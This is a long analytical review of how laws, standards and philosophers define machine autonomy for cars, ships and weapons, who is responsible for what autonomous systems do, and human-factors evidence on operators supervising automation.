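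In May 2026, IMO adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, which deals with functions instead. According to the US Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code* (2026), the code covers autonomous or remote operation of "key functions and systems" on cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026) describes a ship as autonomous if its onboard technology is "designed and verified to control actions without human intervention". Requiring verification makes this stricter than SAE's definition, since a shipbuilder's intention isn't enough.

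*A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (Friedman, 2026) analyses an advanced draft of the code. On Friedman's reading, a ship can be autonomous even if it performs only some functions without human intervention and has a crew aboard. The automated or remote control has to replace functions of the crew, so a high degree of automation isn't sufficient. An ordinary autopilot that holds a heading while an officer keeps watch presumably doesn't make a ship autonomous, although it does most of the steering.

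Friedman's main objection is that the draft also requires human oversight and control, which seems to contradict the definition of an autonomous ship, and that the drafters acknowledge the tension without resolving it. Friedman asks whether a function can ever be completely autonomous if a human must always oversee it. Under the functional definition it can, because an officer ashore may keep the power to stop software that needs no help. But the draft describes control without human "assistance or interaction", and watching a screen and occasionally asking the ship for its position is arguably interaction. That wording causes the contradiction, and changing it to say that the ship does not *need* the interaction would remove it.

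Friedman argues that it is also unclear whether software may run the remote operations centre. If it may, software ashore could direct software at sea with no human involved, although IMO wants people at the core of maritime operations. If only people may run the centre, a ship directed from it might not count as autonomous. As with the satellite run by ground software, anyone applying the code has to state whether *p* is the people ashore or everything ashore.

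IMO states clearly that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when ashore. Friedman finds a possible gap in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which defines pollution as something humans cause. A spill caused by software alone might not count as pollution, although states would still have a duty to prevent pollution from vessels. This reading seems strained, since a court could count the decision to send the ship to sea as a human act, but the convention's drafters had no reason to consider the question.

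Governments still have time to correct the wording. The code has applied voluntarily since 1 July 2026, and the IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

### Critical functions in weapons

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines autonomous weapons by two critical functions, selecting a target and using force against it. This applies the functional definition of autonomy to those two functions. Under this definition, a drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person picks each target and fires. Koniar (2024), in *O definícii autonómnych zbraňových systémov* ("On the definition of autonomous weapon systems"), describes the ICRC's definition as the prevailing view.

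The US Department of Defense has used a similar definition since 2012 and kept it when it updated its directive in 2023. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The word "further" means that switching the weapon on and programming it beforehand don't count as intervention.

Governments have been discussing such weapons for years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their expert group's 2025 working text characterised a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify or select a target, or both, and engage it, without intervention by a human user in those tasks. Like the US definition, this does not consider earlier preparation. It may be broader, however, because it can cover a weapon that identifies a target a person has already selected. For example, if an officer selects a ship on a screen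 and a missile later picks out that ship among several by its shape, the missile has identified the target without selecting it.

Other governments have proposed much narrower definitions. Koniar quotes the British defence ministry's 2018 definition of an autonomous system as one that can understand higher-level intent and direction, then choose a course of action to bring about a desired state. The ministry added that no such weapons existed, that Britain did not intend to develop any, and that its forces would treat weapons as automatic whatever their manufacturers called them. In 2022 China proposed a definition limited to indiscriminate lethal systems that operate without human supervision, cannot be stopped after activation, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

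Some ships carry a gun that detects and shoots down incoming missiles while an officer watches, ready to switch it off. This gun is an autonomous weapon under the US definition because it selects and engages targets without needing the officer. Under the British definition of 2018, it is automatic because it does not understand anyone's intentions. It also falls outside China's definition because the officer can stop it. Britain and China could therefore agree to ban autonomous weapons, as they define them, and keep the gun, but the United States could not.

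The European Defence Agency, which supports military cooperation among EU countries, wants a common taxonomy built on "autonomy as a function". A system could be fully autonomous for some tasks and supervised for others, with levels that vary between phases of a mission. The agency expects this to allow more precise safety assessments and regulation, and clear lines of responsibility. The first two seem plausible, since an assessor could test navigation and target selection separately. But a taxonomy can't establish responsibility by itself. Although SAE has one of the most detailed taxonomies in use, Britain still needed an Act of Parliament to decide who would be responsible for a self-driving car.

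### Koniar's case against both kinds of definition

Koniar sorts the proposed definitions into two groups and argues that neither could become a basis for regulating autonomous weapons. In the first group, which includes the US and Red Cross definitions, autonomy is a relation between human and machine. In the second, which includes the British definition of 2018, autonomy depends on how sophisticated the machine's decision-making is.

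Experts who want to separate autonomous weapons from merely automated ones disagree about where the line falls. Koniar reports that Mary Cummings draws it at probabilistic reasoning, whereas Robert Sparrow requires the weapon to be complex enough that its targets remain somewhat uncertain even when it works perfectly. Taddeo and Blanchard require that the weapon be able to change its internal states in pursuit of a goal. A weapon with ordinary image-recognition software could meet Cummings's standard but fall far short of the British standard. Governments can also exploit the disagreement by setting the standard so high that no weapon meets it.

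Koniar credits the relational group with a common language that people can use whatever their technical knowledge. But it captures only one aspect of autonomy. A robot that detects only visible light loses some of its autonomy in the dark, and a machine that can work for a month differs from one that can work for an hour. A thermostat and a self-driving car may both run unattended, though the car's decisions are far harder. Koniar also questions the line between supervised and fully autonomous weapons. Both select and attack targets by themselves, and a supervised weapon in effect becomes fully autonomous if its supervisor dies in the fighting.

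Much of this criticism applies to definitions that mention only a machine and an operator. SAE and the British legislators also specify the operating conditions, so a car that can't see in the dark can have a feature limited to daylight. Naming the function distinguishes the thermostat from the car. The Automated Vehicles Act addresses the missing supervisor outside its definitions, by requiring the car to cope if the user doesn't respond. A treaty could likewise require a weapon to cease fire when it loses contact with its operator.

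The Act also suggests that Koniar may be asking too much of a definition. The word "autonomously" determines which vehicles the scheme covers, but the Act regulates them mainly through the safety test, the licences and the named companies. A broad definition is tolerable if it only brings a machine within the scheme. The US definition of autonomous weapons could likewise determine only which weapons are covered, while other rules set out which of those are acceptable and where.

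Koniar's conclusion is more persuasive for a ban. If a treaty prohibits whatever meets the definition, the definition alone determines what is banned, and governments will negotiate over it with that in mind. A carmaker that wants to sell self-driving cars must prove that they meet the British definition, whereas a government that wants to keep a weapon must keep it outside the treaty's definition. War also makes it harder to specify the conditions in which a machine will operate. A road authority can list the roads on which a feature works, but an enemy will try to create conditions that the weapon's designers did not list. Koniar's argument is therefore a much stronger objection to making a relational definition the whole of a weapons ban than to using one to decide which machines a detailed set of rules should cover.

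### Two texts that take another course

ISO/IEC 22989 (2022), the international standard for AI vocabulary, defines a system as autonomous if it can change its own goal or its intended domain of use without external intervention, control or oversight. Almost no system meets this definition. Everything below that level, including "full automation", counts as automation, which the standard classes as heteronomous, Kant's term for the opposite of autonomous.

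The ISO/IEC 22989 definition reserves "autonomous" for machines that would raise new questions, such as the goal-revising AI that Totschnig thinks possible. Because changing either the domain of use or the goal is enough, it also admits some odd cases. A cleaning robot that went outside to sweep the neighbour's drive might have changed its domain of use while keeping the same goal. More seriously, the definition conflicts with how other rule-makers use the word. British authorities could authorise a driverless taxi because it can travel autonomously, while its supplier truthfully states in a contract that it is not autonomous under ISO/IEC 22989, which might lead a customer who had read only the contract to expect a driver.

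The EU's AI Act (2024) requires very little autonomy for a machine to count as an AI system. Its definition refers to machines designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", which the preamble explains as some independence from human involvement and some ability to work without human intervention. The Act sets no scale of autonomy and no threshold above that minimum. Under 2025 guidance from the European Commission, the phrase excludes only systems designed to run entirely on manual human involvement. A simple thermostat therefore meets the autonomy requirement, but the Act doesn't cover it because the definition also requires a system to infer from its inputs how to generate its outputs.

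A system's degree of autonomy has very little effect on how the AI Act treats it. The heaviest duties depend mainly on what people use the system for, so software that ranks job applicants generally counts as high-risk even if a recruiter makes the final choice. Its provider must design it so that people can oversee and stop it, and the deployer, the organisation using it, must assign competent people to do so. Basing duties on use avoids arguments about where autonomy begins, but it means the law can distinguish software that recommends from software that decides only through the details of each use.

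### One watcher, six answers

A machine may do its whole job by itself while a person watches it on a screen, ready to stop it at once. The six texts below cover different machines, but each contains a test that can be applied to this arrangement.

| Text | Is the machine autonomous? | Who is answerable under the text |
|---|---|---|
| SAE International | Not a term it uses, but level 4 if the maker designed it to need no watcher | Nobody, since the roles are technical |
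| *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* | No, because of the watcher | The self-driving entity, and on some journeys a licensed operator |
| IMO code | Yes, if someone has verified that it works without intervention | The master |
| US weapons definition | Yes | Nobody in the definition itself |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | No, unless it can change its own goal or domain of use | Nobody |
| EU AI Act | To some degree | The provider and the deployer |

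The British answer differs from the IMO and US ones because only the British definition counts watching, while ready to step in, as taking part in the job. That is sensible for a law that frees people in cars from having to pay attention, since a car that is safe only because somebody is watching shouldn't qualify. The opposite choice is better for weapons, because otherwise a government could exempt any weapon from the rules by assigning a soldier to watch it.

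None of the texts makes a person responsible merely for watching the machine. The self-driving entity is responsible for a car even if none of its staff is watching it, and a master ashore is responsible for a ship while software steers it. Their responsibility rests mostly on decisions someone made before the journey about what the machine could do, where it could go and whether it was fit to leave.

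## Control set in advance, and who is responsible for it

People control a machine in advance by fixing its goals, rules and limits before it runs. Tim McFarland argues that autonomy in a machine is simply this kind of control. On this view, a machine that works without an operator is still under human control, because its program carries out decisions people made earlier. Those people are the obvious ones to hold responsible for what the machine does, though some philosophers have argued that nobody can be held responsible for what certain machines do.

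### A choice that somebody made earlier

McFarland's chapter in Liivoja and Väljataga is built around a simple conditional instruction: if X happens, do A, and otherwise do B. If X is a key press, the person at the keyboard plainly makes the choice, but if X is an event in the machine's surroundings, the machine seems to make it. McFarland imagines a cyber weapon that searches a network for a particular type of database. If a database matches the description in its code, the weapon connects to it and damages it, and otherwise it keeps searching. The developers selected the weapon's targets when they wrote that description, even though the weapon seems to select them itself. A computer can't decline to run an instruction or use discretion about when to apply it.

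This is a good argument that the machine didn't choose, but we can conclude less from it about what the developers chose. They chose a description, and they may not have known everything that fits it. Suppose a hospital on the same network keeps its patients' records in a database of the same type. The weapon will damage those records too. The developers didn't single out the hospital, but they chose a rule that covers it. Whether they are to blame seems to depend on whether they could have found out about the hospital, which can't be determined from the instruction alone.

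Some software also adapts. Certain radars adjust themselves to background noise to keep the rate of false alarms constant, and some computer viruses rewrite their own code to evade security software without changing what they do. Nobody wrote the exact rules that such a program follows at a given moment. McFarland replies that people wrote the higher-level rules that generate them, and that these higher-level rules express the operator's intent. He applies the same reply to software that keeps learning in use. It is least convincing there, because someone can intend a machine to learn without intending what it learns.

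*The Start Button Problem* (Calderonio, 2025) describes a car factory that runs by itself once a person presses a button. One day a part is missing, and the robots build a makeshift one instead of stopping, so the finished car departs from the design. Calderonio denies that the robots decided anything, since they ran a program that made them adaptable. But he also thinks it may be too much to hold whoever pressed the button fully responsible for a harmful result they could neither foresee nor control. If he is right on both points, the next question is whether the person who allowed the robots to improvise is responsible.

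### From the operator to designers and deployers

McFarland then argues that automation changes the relationship between people and machine but does not end it. He borrows an example from William Boothby, another writer on the law of weapons, of an autonomous aircraft carrying out an attack. Somebody chooses the area it will search and how long it may loiter there. Whoever fuels it limits how long it can stay in the air. Planners choose its weapons, and they or the designers decide how closely an object must match a stored description before the aircraft treats it as a target.

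His fullest example is Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that disabled centrifuges at Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz. Its makers could not count on an internet connection inside the plant, so they put all of its logic into the code. Researchers at the security company Symantec studied that code and worked out a possible scenario for the attack, which involved many people.

| People | What they may have done | What this settled |
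|---|---|---|
| An insider, or the authors of an earlier spying program | Stole the plans of the plant's control system | Which equipment the worm would look for |
| Five to ten core developers | Wrote the worm, over perhaps six months | What it would do when it found that equipment |
| Testers and managers | Checked the work, using a copy of the plant's equipment | Whether it was ready to release |
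| Thieves | Took digital certificates from two companies | Whether its files would look trustworthy |
| A contractor or insider, perhaps unknowingly | Carried the worm into the plant | When and where it started |

The scenario doesn't mention whoever ordered the operation, who presumably belongs at the top of the list. A control table for the moment when the centrifuges began to fail would have "software" or "nobody" in most of its cells, yet the sabotage was entirely deliberate. This strongly supports McFarland, but Stuxnet is an unusually favourable example because its makers were targeting one plant and probably had its plans. Engineers who write software for a delivery robot know much less about the streets where a customer will use it.

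In an earlier article, *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (2016), McFarland concluded that when a military system "makes decisions" that the law regulates, control of those decisions and responsibility for them pass from the people who traditionally made them to the people who develop and deploy the system. McFarland added that there may be limits to how well the laws of war can regulate this changed relationship between soldiers and their weapons.

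But responsibility may not shift with control. A soldier who chooses a target knows roughly who is there, while a developer may write the description of a target years earlier, in peacetime, without knowing where anyone will use it. Liivoja and Väljataga point out that knowledge and intent are decisive in international criminal law, and that it is hard to identify the perpetrator of a war crime when many people influenced what a cyber weapon did. States are easier to hold responsible, because one state can breach another's sovereignty without meaning to. If a worm strayed into a neutral country's power station, the state that sent it might therefore be responsible even if no individual was guilty of a crime.

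### Two arguments for a responsibility gap

A responsibility gap is a harm for which someone seems to be responsible although no person meets the usual conditions for responsibility. Matthias (2004) introduced the term in *The responsibility gap* for harms done by machines that learn. He starts from the ordinary rule for machines that don't learn, under which the operator is responsible if the machine works as its manufacturer specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, its manufacturer is. The operating manual sets the boundary between the operator's responsibility and the manufacturer's, because operators learn from it what to expect and so gain control.

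A machine that changes its own rules while working doesn't fit either half of the rule. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift learns the traffic patterns in an office tower by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lift has no flaw in its construction, because a machine that learns this way has to make some errors. But the manufacturer couldn't have warned anyone about this one in the manual, since the lift adjusted its settings after installation.

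Robert Sparrow's 2007 argument concerns a different kind of machine. *Just War and Robots' Killings* (Simpson and Müller, 2015) quotes his central case, in which an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly shown that they want to surrender. The aircraft had reasons for doing so, but they could not justify it. A human pilot would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when an AI is in control. He concludes that there is nobody to try, and that using such weapons is therefore wrong.

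The two arguments rest on these premises.

| Argument | Premise | What the machine must be like for the premise to hold |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias | People are responsible only for what they can control, and control requires being able to predict | Any machine |
| Matthias | Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict everything a learning machine will do | Its behaviour is unforeseeable |
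| Matthias | Nobody else has enough control over it either | Its behaviour is unforeseeable |
| Sparrow | It is wrong to fight with weapons likely to kill unjustly if nobody can answer for those killings | Any weapon |
| Sparrow | The designers can't answer for them, because they can't predict or control what the machine will do | Its behaviour is unforeseeable |
| Sparrow | The commander can't answer for them, because the machine acts for reasons of its own | It chooses independently |
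| Sparrow | The machine can't answer for them, because nobody can punish it | It cannot suffer |

Matthias's argument doesn't depend on the machine making independent choices. His lift has no more will of its own than an ordinary lift, and the argument would apply equally to any machine whose behaviour people can't foresee.

Sparrow's argument that the commander isn't responsible for what the robot does depends on the robot having reasons of its own. Sparrow compares the commander to an officer whose subordinate disobeys orders, and distinguishes the robot from artillery, which also kills people its users never intended to hit. If the robot has no reasons of its own, the comparison with a subordinate fails and the robot looks much more like artillery, whose users are responsible for where they fire it. The argument therefore doesn't apply to a weapon that is autonomous only in the functional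 sense.

Even for more sophisticated machines, Sparrow's argument applies only within a narrow range. The robot must choose independently enough that its commander is not responsible for what it does, but not be so developed that a court could punish it. Sparrow thinks this range exists and that most teenagers fall within it. A robot developed beyond it would probably be a full moral agent, and he sees no moral gain in sending such a robot to war in place of a human soldier.

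### Taking a risk with a machine nobody can predict

Matthias's argument is harder to dismiss, because machines with unforeseeable behaviour already exist. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) gives a counterexample to its first premise. If someone owns equipment that works at random and uses it knowing it is dangerous, they are responsible if it hurts somebody, even though nobody could have predicted what it would do.

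Matthias partly anticipates this. In a footnote he accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising their dangers, but he distinguishes this from responsibility for what a lift did on a particular day. In ordinary life the two are often connected. Firing a gun into the air in a crowded street is an unreasonable risk, so a man who does it is responsible for harming whoever the bullet hits, even though he couldn't have predicted who it would be. Installing a lift that usually shortens everyone's wait is a reasonable risk, so Nyholm's counterexample doesn't settle Matthias's case.

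In their account of reasonable risks, Simpson and Müller first use negligence to deal with Sparrow's grey area. A parent who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home can't escape blame by pointing out that the learner was nearly competent. The same goes, far more seriously, for commanders who arm children, and for those who would arm nearly autonomous robots. Simpson and Müller accept that the grey area is real in other cases, such as the murder of a toddler in Britain in 1993 by two ten-year-olds, whom nobody had armed and sent out. Perhaps nobody was fully responsible for that murder, if the boys' parents couldn't reasonably have foreseen it.

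For machines with less independence, they propose a "tolerance level", the degree of reliability a machine ought to have, given its cost, its value and who bears the risk. A bridge might have to last 100 years in temperatures from −20 to +50°C, carrying vehicles of up to 5 tons. The driver is responsible if it collapses under a 7-ton truck, but if it collapses because the engineer put too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector too. If it collapses in a once-in-300-years flood, there may be nobody to blame, because the money needed to make it withstand such a flood could do more good elsewhere.

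The same division would apply to a robot weapon. Public authorities would have to set a tolerance level, engineers to build to it, and commanders to use the weapon only under the conditions the level was set for. Each would be to blame for killings caused by their failure to do so. If all of them did their duty and the robot still killed a civilian, nobody might be to blame. Simpson and Müller therefore replace Sparrow's responsibility gap with a smaller one, which they think people can accept.

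Whether civilians should accept the risk is a separate question, because they never agreed to it. Simpson and Müller answer by comparing policies for a population of 20 million in which each person has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy would cut the expected deaths to 11, but only by making the risk to a million people five times as high. This is objectionable because it makes some people less safe for the benefit of others. Another policy would remove the risk for half the population and halve it for everyone else, with 10 expected deaths. It is unequal, but nobody is worse off. They argue that robot weapons would be like this second policy if the weapons kept soldiers out of danger, killed fewer civilians than human armies do, and kept the risk to civilians as low as the technology allows.

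A single strike can't show whether a weapon meets its tolerance level, just as one patient's hallucinations can't show whether a malaria drug causes them in more than 1 in 1,000 people. A drug regulator can look at large numbers of patients, but a weapons regulator would need records of many strikes in conditions like those of the next war, and may well not have them.

Having nobody to blame is only one kind of responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. Culpability concerns who deserves blame. Moral accountability concerns who can explain to the people affected what happened, and public accountability concerns who can explain it to the public. Active responsibility concerns who takes steps to prevent harm. One kind of responsibility can exist without another. Simpson and Müller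 think that a drug company may owe compensation to a patient harmed by its drug even if it was right to sell the drug. The company also ought to be able to explain the side effects to the patient, whether or not anyone is at fault.

### Working together, and negotiating who answers

Nyholm also replies more generally that robots such as self-driving cars don't act on their own. He grants them some agency, since a self-driving car pursues a goal, responds to its surroundings and follows traffic rules. But other people set its goals, and it acts under the authority of people who can stop or alter it. He compares it to a child who rakes leaves because a parent asked, with the parent watching. The child does most of the work, but they are working together and the parent is in charge. Similarly, if an adult takes a child along to rob a bank, the adult is responsible even if the child holds the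 gun.

The bank robbery makes the conclusion look easier than it is, because the adult wanted the bank robbed, while a car's owner doesn't want a collision. The child with the rake is a better comparison. If the rake hits a passer-by, the parent isn't automatically to blame. People would ask whether the child was old enough for the job and whether the parent was paying attention. Working together may establish which people to ask about, but finding out whether any of them is at fault still requires something like Simpson and Müller's duties.

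Nyholm compares two real crashes. In February 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in California, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. That May, a man died when his Tesla, in "autopilot" mode, hit a truck that its sensors had missed. Tesla said that the customer was "always in control and responsible". Nyholm attributes the companies' different responses to who supervised the car. The driver was supposed to supervise the Tesla, while Google's engineers monitored and updated Google's cars. But after the crashes, both companies promised to improve their cars, so Tesla's engineers also had some control over how its cars drove.

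Merel Noorman and Deborah Johnson would expect such disagreements. In *Negotiating autonomy and responsibility in military robots* (2014), they argue that designers, armies, regulators and others negotiate who is responsible for a robot while they decide what it will do and how people will work with it. Nothing in the robot's technology determines the outcome. A more autonomous robot need not mean less human responsibility, because the people involved can agree to take on more.

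This description seems right, and it is encouraging because it means people can close a gap in responsibility by making arrangements before anything goes wrong. The obvious risk is that the parties to a negotiation are not equally powerful, and a carmaker that writes the terms of use can assign responsibility to a driver who never discussed them. An assignment is therefore not fair just because people arrived at it.

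### Tracking and tracing

One candidate is "meaningful human control", a phrase that became common in the debate on autonomous weapons. According to Nathan Wood (2026), the campaigner Richard Moyes coined it while calling for such control over individual attacks, but he and his organisation, Article 36, barely explained what it required. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a theory adapted from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. People with severe agoraphobia may fail the first condition if they see someone in danger on the street and can't bring themselves to go out and help.

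For machines, the version of this condition is called tracking. A system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, however many devices stand between a person and the result. It must also respond to the relevant facts, and it would have to behave differently if either the reasons or the facts changed. A system can fail this condition even if its answers have been right so far. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It did well on its photographs only because most of the wolves had snow behind them, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

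The other condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A driver too drunk to control the car is still responsible for a crash, because responsibility traces back to the sober decision to drink before driving.

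Tracking and tracing can both be satisfied without anyone operating the machine. The reasons the system must respond to may be those of a designer or a legislator, and the person who understands the system may never touch it. Suppose a port's safety manager decides that driverless cranes must stop whenever someone walks into the yard, tests them in fog and at night, and knows that the inquiry will start with the safety office if a crane crushes a docker. The manager satisfies tracing even while asleep at home, and the cranes satisfy tracking if they do stop. A control-room operator who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop but may satisfy neither condition.

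Meaningful human control also requires that the same person understand the system and be responsible for it. A system may be outside such control if only its programmers understand its limits and only its commanders expect to answer for it. This seems common in large organisations. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list of what a general would need to consider before using an autonomous weapon, including its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that place, whether anyone could switch it off in time, and whether the enemy could take it over. Generals may be unable to assess all this even if they are ordered to.

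Control in this sense doesn't make a system good. A commander who knowingly uses a weapon that can't comply with the laws of war, to gain an advantage, may satisfy both conditions, and is guilty partly because they do.

Wood objects that tracking demands too much. He controls the thermostat in his office, but it can't detect that a visiting colleague has a medical condition and will fall ill if the room is cold. If he forgets to turn up the heating, he has neglected his duty, but he still controlled the thermostat. Likewise, someone who fires blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it with criminal negligence. Wood adds that international law doesn't require weapons to track reasons, since weapons aren't expected to make decisions.

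Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can partly answer this, because their "system" includes the people as well as the device. If the host would have turned up the heating on remembering the visitor's condition, the system can respond to that reason. But if the host could set the thermostat only in the morning, and forgot the condition then, nothing in the system would respond to it for the rest of the day. They would then have to say that the heating was out of control, which seems wrong for a thermostat, though less so for a weapon that nobody can recall after children enter the area. Both sides could agree that someone is answerable in each case, so they disagree mainly about what "control" means.

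### Extending a will, or handing it over

Wood's own test is whether a machine extends its user's will or lets the user hand over the decision, and he calls the two kinds "will-extending" and "will-offloading" systems. Suppose a soldier wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square and has a weapon that recognises tanks by radar, sound and vibration. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer, so the soldier keeps it away from building sites or releases it at night when no builders are at work. Nobody can recall the weapon after launch, yet it extends the soldier's will because the soldier knew its weakness and planned around it. If it hits a bulldozer anyway, the soldier knowingly took that risk.

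Wood's main example of will-offloading is software that recommends targets and leaves the decision to a person. People tend to defer to a recommendation they hear before forming their own view, especially if they believe the computer has used more information. An analyst who approves whatever the software suggests has stopped deciding, even though every approval is formally the analyst's and the software seems to leave its user more power than a weapon that nobody can recall does. Wood doesn't think all such software has this effect, and he allows that good design and training can prevent it.

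A control table could make the analyst seem more in control than the soldier, because it would list the analyst under "Approve" for every strike and the soldier only under "Set goals and limits". Wood's distinction corrects that impression, but it depends on how people use a machine rather than on the kind of machine. A soldier who accepts the manufacturer's default settings without reading them has also handed over the decision, whereas an analyst who checks each recommendation against other evidence has kept control of it.

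Wood's argument also requires that users be competent enough to foresee roughly what the machine will do, and that the machine not go on learning after they release it. The limits on where and against what users deploy it must also be narrow. According to the ICRC (2026), armed forces already use autonomous weapons against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where there are no civilians and often under human supervision. It warns that militaries are now loosening these limits. A soldier whose target area is a whole city instead of one empty square has decided much less about whom the same weapon will hit.

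### What a control table can assign

Nyholm ends with five questions for working out who is most responsible for what a robot does: who supervises and controls it; who can start it, take over or stop it; whose preferences it follows; who is best placed to observe it; and who understands, at least in outline, how it works. A reader can answer most of the first four from a control table's columns for setting goals, monitoring, stopping and reassigning. The table has no column for understanding, which tracing also requires. Nyholm adds that responsibility can depend on people's roles and on who owns the machine, which the table doesn't record either.

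A table of who controls what can guide an investigation, but it cannot settle who is to blame. Suppose the reconnaissance aircraft that lost its radio link films people in their gardens on its way home, and they complain. The table lists nobody under "Stop" for the camera, so it would be unfair to blame the operator for failing to switch it off. It lists the commander as the one who set the camera's goals and limits, which is a good reason to question the commander but not to find the commander at fault. An investigator would still need to know whether the commander realised that the route home might cross a town, whether the software offered a way to turn the camera off, and whether anyone had a duty to check. If someone jammed the radio link on purpose, the person most to blame may not be in the table.

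A table could also list, next to each power, who decided to place it there, when, and what that person knew about the machine's limits. If the entry under "Stop" were "nobody", a reader could then identify who approved a design that nobody could stop. This follows McFarland's advice to look for the earlier decision, and it would help establish whether the same person had both the knowledge and the responsibility. To judge whether the decision was reasonable, an investigator would still need something like a tolerance level.

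People can also use a table to assign responsibility, by agreeing that whoever holds a power must answer for how they use it. Legislators do something similar when they attach duties to a company or a ship's master. The agreement makes it clear whom to sue, or who must explain what went wrong, but the assignment can still be unfair. For example, a company could write a driver's name under "Stop" for a car that must be stopped within half a second, and the driver would then be responsible for failing to do something that nobody could do.

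## Whether operators can use the control they are assigned

If a control table lists "operator" under "Stop", the operator is allowed to stop the machine and has a way to do it. But the operator may not notice in time that the machine needs stopping, or may no longer know how to take over. Human factors researchers, who study people at work with machines, have examined this problem for more than forty years. Much of their evidence suggests that automating most of a task can make people worse at the part they still do.

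### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation*, by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), discusses mainly industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Bainbridge argues that designers try to remove operators because they think operators are unreliable, but designers make mistakes too, and they leave the operator whatever they can't work out how to automate. The operator tends to be left with an arbitrary collection of jobs, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails.

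Operators need skill to take over from a machine. When experienced operators move a process to a new level, they make few adjustments and the output changes smoothly, whereas beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may handle the controls like a beginner. Operators also have to take over when something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reports a worry that the automated plants of her time depended on people who had learned by running them manually, and that later operators would never acquire those skills.

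An operator who takes over also needs to know what the process is doing at that moment. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their turn at the controls to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over in an emergency has no such preparation.

Citing experiments on vigilance, Bainbridge writes that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. An automatic alarm can monitor the machine instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Some plants make operators keep a written log so that they pay attention, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

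Bainbridge argues that a person asked to check a computer's decisions has been given an "impossible task". A company installs the computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person. The person checking them can't repeat the computer's work at the same speed and can only judge whether the result seems acceptable. This may be close to impossible when a computer balances dozens of variables in a chemical plant, but some results are much easier to check than to produce. A passenger can see that a car is heading for a ditch without knowing how its software steers.

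### Why functions don't move one at a time

Engineers have long divided work between people and machines using lists of what each does better, called Fitts lists after the psychologist Paul Fitts. Bainbridge objected that this approach leaves out how the person and the computer will work together, and how the person will stay skilled and motivated. In 2002, Sidney Dekker and David Woods took the objection further, arguing that giving a function to a machine also changes the rest of a person's work, often in ways that nobody planned.

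Automating one function can weaken an operator's control over another, which is easy to forget when a control table lets anyone change one row at a time. In the earlier example of the reconnaissance aircraft, the operator points the camera and confirms the software's marks on vehicles. Suppose an update lets the software point the camera too. The operator's name stays under "Approve" for marking vehicles, but the approval is now less well informed. An operator who has followed a lorry with the camera may know that it just left a school, which a series of marked pictures may not show.

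Automation can also have good side effects. Bainbridge describes an experiment in which pilots using an autopilot planned more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because the autopilot left them free to think. But they planned in less depth when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them.

This makes a general table of effects hard to write. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, cite a US aviation report on airlines that had given their pilots rigid levels of automation. Several of the airlines dropped the levels because pilots switch on devices such as the autopilot and automatic throttle independently of one another. Four devices, each on or off, allow 16 combinations. If Dekker and Woods are right, designers have to test not only each device but also the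 combinations people will use.

### Eighteen experiments

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, expect more automation to improve results and reduce workload while it functions properly, but to worsen performance when it fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Several of them had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments.

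Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. A design counted as more automated if the machine worked at a higher level within one of the four stages from sensing to acting, or if it also took on a later stage. No experiment compared designs that were each ahead in a different stage, so the designs could always be ranked. For each experiment, the researchers ranked the designs by degree of automation and by result, then used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed. Tau runs from −1 for opposite rankings to +1 for identical ones.

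| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it failed | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

The averages fit the lumberjack effect, but the average for workload narrowly missed statistical significance. Results also varied widely between experiments, and two of the 12 found that more automation strongly increased workload. The measure of awareness is debatable because it sometimes included errors, such as following bad advice from the machine, that could equally count as poor performance.

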